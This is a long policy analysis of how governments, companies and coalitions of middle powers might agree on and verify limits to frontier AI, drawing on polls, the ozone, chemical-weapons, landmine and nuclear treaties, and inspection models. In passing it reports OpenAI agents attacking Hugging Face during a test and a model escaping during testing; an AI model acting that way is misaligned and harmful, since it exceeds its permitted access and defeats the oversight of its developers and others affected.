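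Some of these findings should apply to AI. Americans would probably dislike a treaty that bound only their own companies, and they might accept an independent inspectorate more readily than a UN one. But China's participation would matter more than the number of countries, and the experiment didn't test its effect. The effects of slower AI also can't be expressed as an amount on a household bill. An opponent could say it would delay a cancer drug, while a supporter could say it would make a job last a few more years. The respondents also made their choices without seeing any opposing advertisements.

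### Polls on AI

The nearest thing to Forsberg's appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden. FLI's statement is as short as Forsberg's appeal but vaguer, because it names no government and gives no test for deciding which models the ban would cover. Forsberg named the two governments that had to act and the weapons they had to stop making.

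FLI published a poll alongside the statement. The table compares it with a Gallup survey and a YouGov survey for ControlAI, a British group that campaigns for limits on AI. The questions are paraphrased.

| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | About 2,300 British adults | Should the law forbid the development of AI that is smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
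| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 American adults | Should government keep rules for AI safety even if AI develops more slowly, or cut rules to develop it faster? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| FLI, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never; 5% wanted fast, unregulated development |

Gallup's result is probably the most trustworthy, since the other two polls came from groups that want limits. FLI's 64% also combines people who want proof of safety first with people who never want the technology, and they would disagree once a company claimed to have the proof. None of the three questions mentioned that China might pull ahead. Given the freeze polls, that omission looks serious for anyone proposing that one country stop alone, though less so for a treaty that binds both countries.

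Fewer pollsters have asked about international agreements. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had American voters read arguments for and against several AI policies. Roughly three in four then favoured an international body to inspect large AI projects. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) judges that public support for limits looks plausible in the United States and Britain but that data for most countries are sparse.

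The gap is worst for China. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of attitudes to AI covered 25 countries, but not China. Ipsos polled there in 2024 and found that 83% of Chinese respondents expected AI products to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This suggests that Chinese people are more optimistic, but they could like AI products and still want a limit on superintelligence. People may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they disagree with a national policy. China's leaders don't need to win elections, but they do pay attention to public anger, and nobody outside the government knows how much anger a serious AI accident would cause.

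People who agree with a policy in a poll also may not care enough about it to change their vote. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, few named AI. Suppose 70,000 of a legislator's voters favour an AI treaty and 30,000 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 8% of the opponents would change their vote over it, backing the treaty would win her 1,400 votes and lose her 2,400, so she would be sensible to oppose it even though most of her voters favour it.

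All these polls predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, so concern may well have grown since. To find out whether that concern matters politically, pollsters would have to ask which issues people would vote on, and ask again a few months after news coverage has faded.

### Why chemical companies changed sides

Opponents may care more than supporters because their jobs are at stake. *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods* (Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve, 2017) found that workers in polluting industries were 7 percentage points less likely to support climate cooperation than workers in cleaner ones. Their employers have even more at stake and far more money to spend. Yet American chemical companies eventually supported two major treaties that regulated them.

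When scientists first linked CFCs to ozone loss in 1974, the American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of them. It called the theory unproven and helped organise the industry against regulation, although it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely gave up around 1981, when new rules seemed unlikely. The substitutes it had found would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

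In September 1986 the CFC industry's alliance said it would accept an international limit on the growth of CFC production. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. But in early March 1988, after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

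The science mattered, but by 1986 DuPont also had commercial reasons to prefer a treaty. Environmentalists had sued the US government to force it to regulate CFCs, and members of Congress were preparing their own limits. American companies risked being bound by a law that didn't apply to their European competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the replacements. Some Europeans suspected that it already had a secret substitute, though there is little evidence for that.

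The Chemical Weapons Convention required less of industry, since companies weren't selling the weapons it banned, but they did have to accept inspections and file reports. Their American trade association advised the negotiators for years, helped rehearse inspections at factories and obtained protections for trade secrets. The treaty also required members to stop trading certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify it.

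The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. The Senate approved it five days earlier by 74 votes to 26, with 29 Republicans in favour. Jesse Helms and other opponents had argued that it would burden American business, but that argument was hard to maintain when the businesses themselves supported the treaty. Industry support was not the only reason it passed. A Republican president had signed the treaty, Bob Dole dropped his earlier opposition, and President Clinton accepted 28 conditions to satisfy doubtful senators.

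In both cases, the companies could manage without what the treaty took away. The treaty also bound their foreign competitors, and they would have lost business by staying outside it. DuPont also expected a national law to regulate it if there was no treaty.

### What AI companies have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The signatories included senior figures such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

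The AI workers who signed the open letter asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. In the letter, which the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they explain that companies and countries are all under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, but said in a statement, which Zvi also quotes, that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

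By September, Amodei no longer wanted to wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, as some banks do with supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
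2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with proper attention to verification.

Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to admit evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path. Such agreement among rivals is unusual, but it covers only the first step and the general direction. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold what they developed from public release. Withholding a release would do little about a model that escapes during testing,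 as one did at OpenAI.

In November, Amodei went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace frontier development as a whole. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, so even the most outspoken of these chief executives is far from supporting the halt MIRI proposes.

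### Whether they have DuPont's reasons

Under a shared limit, AI companies could keep selling their existing models, and they would save some of the cost of training new ones just to keep up with each other. But frontier AI is nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and investors are paying for models that don't exist yet. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, talks of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A market that size would be very hard to believe in if a treaty held Anthropic's models at today's level. Google and Meta could absorb a limit more easily because they have large advertising businesses.

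The companies do want rules that apply equally to their competitors. The experts Nolan quotes say the companies are looking for a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and enforce such rules. They can't easily arrange this privately, because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their output. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. The rules would also have to cover Chinese companies, or the American ones would be in the position DuPont feared.

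The most obvious gap is the lack of any penalty for staying outside. In September, Aguirre's *Statement* for FLI (2026) called on every country to license AI developers and bar companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. If the European Union and a few other large markets did this together, a developer that refused safety checks would lose customers, much as American chemical exporters would have. Like existing European rules, this wouldn't cover models used only internally, so governments might also need to restrict the developer's supply of chips.

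American companies also have less reason than DuPont did to expect a strict national law. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes a delay in signing to industry pushback, including from the investor and former White House AI adviser David Sacks. This is one outsider's account, and it doesn't identify the companies that objected.

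Other parts of the industry oppose strict rules more openly. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Even some legislators seem to doubt that law will be enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI laws said that the only way to prevent a catastrophe was probably for the companies to coordinate their pace of development.

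### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor checks both the monitoring and the internal team's work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

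An outside auditor may notice what employees have learned to ignore, and board members who receive a written warning can't later say they didn't know. Amodei sees the accord as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so one company could hire a strict auditor and another a lenient one.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord also creates no new legal requirements, though its terms might later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't give the companies the help they wanted with slowing down together. It resembles the freeze resolution that Reagan endorsed, because politicians can now point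 to an agreement on AI safety that doesn't limit the speed of development.

### Rules that would hold back rivals

Many people suspect that the leading companies want regulation to protect their lead. Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

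Amodei's critics can cite some of his own positions. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead, and he wants to keep export controls on China. Anthropic replies that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It says it worries about people using them for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and wants action against large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's.

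His defenders have a reasonable case too. A company that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up, so the leader has the most to lose if the others cheat. Anthropic has also begun to let in evaluators who could publicly embarrass it. And a rule can be good even if its supporters have selfish motives. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, but restricting them still helped the ozone layer.

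Asking whom a rule would burden is more useful than guessing at motives. A speed limit that covers only the most capable models would burden Anthropic and OpenAI first. An expensive licence for every developer would mostly burden small companies, and chip export controls burden China. Amodei supports both speed limits and export controls, but negotiators don't have to accept them together. They could offer China the speed limit with equal inspections and postpone the argument over chips, although Beijing would still object that the limit preserved America's lead.

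### Signs that support is only verbal

Real supporters accept some cost. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. These actions are stronger evidence than any signature, though a company might take them to protect itself and still oppose a treaty. There is reason for doubt when:

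- A company supports a limit "at some point" but won't say what would trigger it.
- It promises only what it already does, or holds back a product while the research continues at full speed.
- Its executives praise regulation while its lobbyists or a political fund they finance work to weaken each bill.
- Outsiders can't see the terms. In September a coalition that included the advocacy group ARI (2026) had to ask Trump to publish the framework for testing models under his June order.
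- Legislators vote for a resolution and then fund the opposite, as the House did with the freeze and the MX.

An advocate could test a company's sincerity by asking it to support a draft law with specific numerical limits. If Anthropic publicly backed a speed limit that would have delayed one of its own recent models, Amodei's essays would be much harder to dismiss as marketing.

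## Building a coalition of states without the leading powers

Supporters who can't yet persuade Washington or Beijing can start with the governments that already agree with them. In the late 1990s, a group of mostly small and medium-sized states took this approach to landmines and produced a treaty in about a year without the United States, Russia or China.

### The landmine treaty

Anti-personnel mines are cheap, and they keep killing people long after a war ends. In 1992 six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Governments took up the problem at a UN conference that worked by consensus, so any military power could block a ban. In May 1996 the conference agreed only on tighter restrictions, such as requiring that detectors be able to find the mines, and gave armies up to nine years to comply.

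Canada held its own conference in Ottawa that October for states that favoured a ban. On the final day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. He had consulted hardly anyone, and some diplomats resented it. But everyone now had a deadline, and Austria was already drafting the treaty.

A core group of about a dozen states, including Austria, Norway, Mexico and South Africa, planned the talks together with the campaigners. Two of their rules made it very hard for a hostile government to block the treaty:

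- Only states that had declared their support for a total ban could take full part in the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997. The rest could watch.
- If the negotiators failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide.

The United States joined late and asked for changes. It wanted to keep its mines in Korea and some mines that it packaged with anti-tank weapons, and to have up to nine years to comply. The other delegations gave it an extra day to find support, and it then withdrew its proposals. In December, 122 states signed a ban with no exceptions.

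The organisers of the landmine treaty chose a ban without exceptions over American participation. This was probably the right choice, because if they had made an exception for Korea, they would have found it hard to refuse one to any other country with a dangerous border. The ban could also work without the United States, since a country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers whatever the Americans do, and most armies could manage without mines.

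Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also seems to have influenced some countries that stayed out. The United States stopped making anti-personnel mines in 1997, and in 2014 President Obama promised to follow most of the treaty's terms outside Korea. But Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine, a treaty member, in 2024. Russia never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine.

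After Russia invaded Ukraine, five countries bordering Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines, but its parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The treaty's terms prevented Ukraine from leaving during the war, so it declared its membership suspended, which several other members said the treaty does not allow.

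These countries gave up mines while they felt safe and wanted them back when a powerful country outside the treaty became a threat. An AI coalition could lose members in the same way if a country outside it built an AI system that frightened them.

### How many states it takes

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink used the landmine ban as an example of a "norm cascade". A norm is a shared expectation about how a state should behave. Campaigners first have to persuade governments one at a time. Once about a third of states have adopted the norm, many others follow quickly, often because their leaders don't want to look backward or isolated. By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, about 60 states supported the landmine ban in May 1997, and twice as many signed it seven months later.

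They add that the early adopters have to include some "critical states", without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. People who quote the figure of one third sometimes leave out this condition. Britain and France were critical to the mine ban because both produced mines, unlike countries that had never made or used them. Both came to support the ban in mid-1997, after elections brought in new governments. Not every critical state has to agree, since the cascade happened without the United States.

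The nuclear ban treaty has attracted many states, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, which forbids its members to have nuclear weapons. More than 70 have joined, over a third of the UN's 193 members. The nuclear-armed states all boycotted the talks, and the NATO allies that rely on American nuclear weapons haven't joined either. Norway hosted the 2013 conference that helped start the movement for a ban, but after a change of government it stayed away from the negotiations. By most estimates, China has more than doubled its arsenal since the vote.

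Supporters of the nuclear ban reply that stigma works slowly. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, and the treaty allows a nuclear-armed state that changes its mind to join first and disarm afterwards. Both may matter one day, but the treaty has not yet removed any warheads.

### Working inside a larger negotiation

States can also form a coalition within talks that include the great powers. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, began meeting quietly with ministers from rich and poor countries. In the last week of the conference they announced themselves as the High Ambition Coalition. It included the European Union and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The United States joined a day later and Brazil two days after that.

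The coalition wanted the agreement to mention a 1.5°C limit on warming, which low-lying islands needed to survive, and to make countries review their efforts every five years. It got both, although countries promise only to pursue the 1.5°C limit and each sets its own pledge. The coalition's size made it awkward for China and India to claim to speak for the developing world. It is hard to say how much the coalition changed the outcome, because its members never agreed on a common text and the United States gave up very little to join.

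De Brum's method requires an existing negotiation, and there isn't one on frontier AI. Governments can exchange views in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, but it has no mandate to write an agreement. Until it has one, an AI coalition will look more like the early landmine group than like de Brum's coalition, except that it does not yet include any of the critical states.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

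The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, started the nearest thing to such a group. By 16 September Støre was already contacting other leaders. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he said that if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. Five days later he and Stubb published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

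1. Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

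Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the atomic agency has inspectors and a treaty that obliges most states to admit them. Hindustan Times points out that the call is not binding and names no thresholds. It also does not ask anyone to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

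The first demand has a gap, too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so evaluators would also have to check how safely a company runs its tests.

The official list at launch has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. News reports give other totals, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. France is not on the list, although Aguirre reports that Macron asked for stronger controls at the UN the day after the launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, adds that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed either.

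Twenty countries are less than a third of the 65 or so that Finnemore and Sikkink's rule would require. More countries have since taken an interest. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on 28 October, after which Støre and Stubb said experts would study possible international mechanisms, as Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports. Romania, which was not on the September list, took part and offered to share its experience in thematic groups, according to Prompt Media's *Dan Neculăescu, la reuniunea la nivel înalt* (2026).

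Norway has also continued to pursue the subject in smaller settings. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. On 12 November, Norway and Britain agreed in a non-binding statement to share methods for testing models, and they plan a more specific memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

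France, meanwhile, started its own call. On 9 November, Macron brought together the leaders of eight countries, including Britain, Japan, Canada, Norway and Finland. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary also took part. Unlike the September text, the resulting Paris Call has companies among its signatories. Developers promised to admit qualified independent experts and to build ways to shut down their models. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale cross-border harm. The signatories also plan a public collection of test results, excluding sensitive ones.

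OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the Paris Call, but the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The French announcement sets no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Japan's prime minister said after the meeting that states might monitor models in different ways. That is true, but such flexibility would let each government decide that what it already does is enough.

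The two calls may both be useful. The Norwegian and Finnish one is for an institution that could verify what companies do, while companies and a senior American official attended the French one. But a busy foreign ministry may sign both and consider the matter dealt with. Unlike Axworthy, neither group has named a date and a place for signing something binding.

### The Red Lines deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that are already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Campaigners launched it in September 2025 with the support of former heads of state, ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from the leading AI companies, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

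The organisers expected a text built around human extinction to put off most heads of state, so they wrote about losing meaningful human control instead. Leaders may well find such a text easier to sign. The September 2026 call also refers to human control and doesn't mention extinction.

The campaigners were less specific about what to prohibit. They gave examples of red lines but left the choice to governments. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* mocks them for this and says their only concrete proposal is that an agreement should include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee it.

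Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The Shenzhen understanding about humans and military operations is probably the nearest thing to a red line that the two leading powers have agreed on this year, and it has neither verification nor an oversight body. At a summit in Barbados in the last weeks of his term, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The summit did not aim at a treaty, but he wants states to draw up the framework within the following year, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

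Axworthy had allowed slightly less time, about 14 months. But he was a minister setting a date for a conference his own government would host, and dozens of states already wanted the same ban. The Red Lines campaigners set a deadline for others to meet, before any government had offered to host the talks or anyone had agreed on what to ban. They did bring the idea to the attention of many governments, and a campaign can survive a missed deadline. It would help if the next date came from a government willing to host the talks.

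### What the middle powers could use

A coalition of middle powers would be more effective if its members could penalize those who refuse to cooperate. Some middle powers control things that AI companies need, though several of the most important of these states have not signed the September call.

| Who | What they control | Signed at launch? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A market of about 450 million people | The Commission and 8 of 27 members |
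| Netherlands | The only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips | Yes |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Sites and electricity for very large data centres | Yes |
| Taiwan | Factories that make most of the advanced AI chips | No |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory those chips use | No |
| Japan | Chemicals and equipment for chip factories | No |
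| Britain | One of the most experienced government bodies for testing AI models | No |

Market access is the easiest form of leverage to use, because the European Union already regulates AI models sold there. In a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron said companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before entering a market. How much a coalition could achieve this way depends on what it asks for.

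Suppose an American company expects to lose $15 billion if a coalition of countries shuts it out of their markets. If the coalition asks for independent testing that would cost $1 billion, the company will comply. If the coalition asks for a training limit that the company expects to cost $40 billion in future sales, it will leave those markets. To get the training limit, the coalition would need to include a much larger share of the company's customers, perhaps by adding Japan and India. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a coalition is more likely to get testing than a training limit by restricting market access.

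The United States can also retaliate. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Macron called this "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that European leaders asked Washington to share the latest models at the G7 summit a few days later. European leaders would find it hard to threaten to keep the models out while asking for access to them. They could instead offer to protect the models from theft and share what their testers find in exchange for access.

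Chip-making equipment is, in theory, a stronger source of leverage. Nobody can currently build new factories for the most advanced chips on a commercial scale without Dutch machines. But the machines contain American parts, so the United States could stop the Dutch from making them. Refusing to sell new machines would also take years to have much effect, because factories could keep using their existing machines as long as someone maintained them. The Dutch have so far used this power against China, at American urging, and using it against the United States would put their own security at risk. Eleven of the 20 countries that signed in September are in NATO.

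Testing bodies can't compel anyone, but companies have reasons to cooperate with them. Good testers find dangerous flaws, and passing a respected institute's tests reassures customers. If American and Chinese officials ever wanted to check each other's models, they might also need testers who worked for neither side. Singapore would be a more plausible choice than Britain, which China would probably see as too close to the United States.

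Votes matter mainly at the UN. The General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and appointed the members over American opposition, so a majority could set up another body in the same way. But it couldn't make a company in California give that body access. A majority would also need many poorer countries, which want practical help. According to Mediafax, a UN official said that rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents and the poorest countries have six. A coalition that paid for more of these teams would gain votes and make an accident in one of those countries less dangerous.

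A more ambitious plan is for middle powers to become critical states by building frontier models themselves. Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* describes a memo in which research institutes in five countries argue that a group of middle powers could still afford to do this, though not for much longer. Building the models would give these countries something to give up in a negotiation, but they would also have joined the race, and after spending billions on a model, their finance ministers might no longer want a limit.

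### Whether such a coalition binds anyone who matters

The obvious objection is that these countries have no frontier AI development to give up. Britain and France made landmines, so a ban changed what they did. But none of the 20 countries that signed in September is home to a company at the frontier of AI. If all of them banned training superintelligence tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors could carry on as before.

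American companies are building very large data centres abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates. If a coalition without the United States or China agreed not to host training runs above a certain size unless they were inspected, it would remove some of the places a company might move to if its own government became stricter. For now this would only inconvenience the companies, but it would matter much more if Washington or Beijing adopted its own limits.

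Supporters also reply that a coalition can prepare terms for the leading powers to accept later. One precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland began proposing at the UN in 1958 that states should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The General Assembly adopted its resolution unanimously in 1961, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1968. But that treaty suited the superpowers because it mostly restricted other states, while a limit on frontier training would restrict the leading powers first.

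Sweden's work on detecting nuclear tests is a better model. In 1976 it persuaded a disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of scientists to work out how to detect underground explosions by sharing earthquake measurements. The scientists spent nearly two decades building and testing a network to do this, even when the superpowers were not negotiating a complete test ban. When talks on a test ban treaty began in 1994, much of the verification system was ready. The treaty has still not entered into force, but the network has detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests.

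The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, notes that Washington and Beijing have set up a channel for AI incidents without saying publicly what counts as one. It urges India and other middle powers to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the definitions between themselves. A coalition of states such as Norway, Singapore and Kenya could start by writing a common reporting form and using it for every serious AI incident on their territory. American and Chinese officials would then have a tested definition that they could adopt without acknowledging that other countries wrote it.

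The coalition can also do harm by finishing a treaty without the United States and China, since both could easily reject a text they had no part in writing, as the nuclear powers rejected the nuclear ban. Trump already describes international rules for AI as globalist regulation, and Chinese officials may see a text drafted largely by NATO members as an American plan. The coalition would do better to finish the technical parts and leave the limits undecided, even if that disappoints its own campaigners.

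## Bringing rival powers to an agreement

A coalition of smaller states can prepare forms and tests, but a limit on frontier AI needs the consent of the United States and China. Each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspections could supply that proof, but they could also help a rival steal a model or find a weakness to attack.

### Why arms control is rare

States rarely agree to limit weapons, even though limits save both sides money and a state that fears cheating can ask for inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections are the main obstacle, because an inspector who can tell whether a state is cheating usually sees more than that.

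Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons, so the inspectors had good reason to search it. But the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

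In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal that relies on inspection is possible only if some level of inspection would reveal enough that the inspected state would expect to lose by cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

Slightly simplified, the first condition is [p + d(1 − p)]R ≥ pG − k. Here p is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, and d is the chance that inspectors notice the work if it hasn't succeeded yet. R is what the state loses when the deal collapses, G is what it gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the secret work. The state loses R even if it succeeds, because its rival soon finds out about a finished weapon.

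Suppose p is 20%, R is 20, G is 70 and k is 2. The right side is then 12, and the left side is at least as large only if inspectors notice at least half of all attempts. Suppose also that inspections that notice more than 60% of attempts would reveal so much that the rival would take advantage. The table shows what happens when the state learns to build the weapon faster, and when engineers then find a less revealing way to inspect. All the numbers are invented.

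| Chance that a year of secret work succeeds | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the state can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 60% | Yes |
| 25% | 70% | 60% | No |
| 25%, with less revealing inspections | 70% | 80% | Yes |

In the second row, neither government has become more hostile or less honest, but no deal is possible any more.

States have sometimes avoided the need for inspectors by limiting only what they could see from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards, but not aircraft, because a factory for airliners could switch to making bombers. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to the first limits on long-range missiles without inspectors because satellites could count missile silos.

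The other way is to redesign the inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors looking for medium-range missiles be allowed to go "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. A later proposal gave inspectors continuous access to a single factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

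Other scholars think domestic politics is the larger obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks object mostly because the other side won't allow strong enough inspections. This is probably right in many cases, but not all. When the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, some senators worried that American warheads would become unreliable without testing, a concern that inspections in Russia could not have addressed.

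### Data centres and model weights

Governments could probably limit the number and size of the largest data centres without entering them, because these sites take a long time to build, use as much electricity as a city, and have cooling equipment that satellites can see. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so a limit on data centres would also hold back ordinary uses of AI that neither government wants to give up.

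To check training itself, inspectors would need to know something about what the chips are doing. They could copy a model's weights or learn about military projects, customers' data and unpublished training methods in the same building. These risks limit how much inspection a state can safely allow. But if leaders think superintelligence would be decisive, they will be strongly tempted to cheat, so states will need more inspection.

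A general right to enter AI laboratories would therefore probably fail for the same reason as "anytime, anywhere" inspections. Narrower arrangements have a better chance:

- Inspectors could count chips and check their seals without connecting anything to them.
- A device on the network cables could measure how much data the chips exchange, which is usually high during a large training run, and report only whether a run had passed the limit.
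- Testers could question a model on its owner's computers and never handle the weights.

Under these arrangements, the host might suspect that the device transmits secrets, and the visitors might suspect that the host has tampered with it. Testers could also learn how good a rival's model is at breaking into computers, which a government may want to keep secret. Rival powers have not yet tried anything like this with AI, so nobody knows how well it would work.

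A limit is easier to check when small violations don't matter much. Coe and Vaynman note that a state allowed 100 nuclear weapons needs less watching than a state allowed none, because one hidden bomb would matter less. An AI training limit set far below the dangerous level would leave a similar margin for small violations, though nobody knows where that level is.

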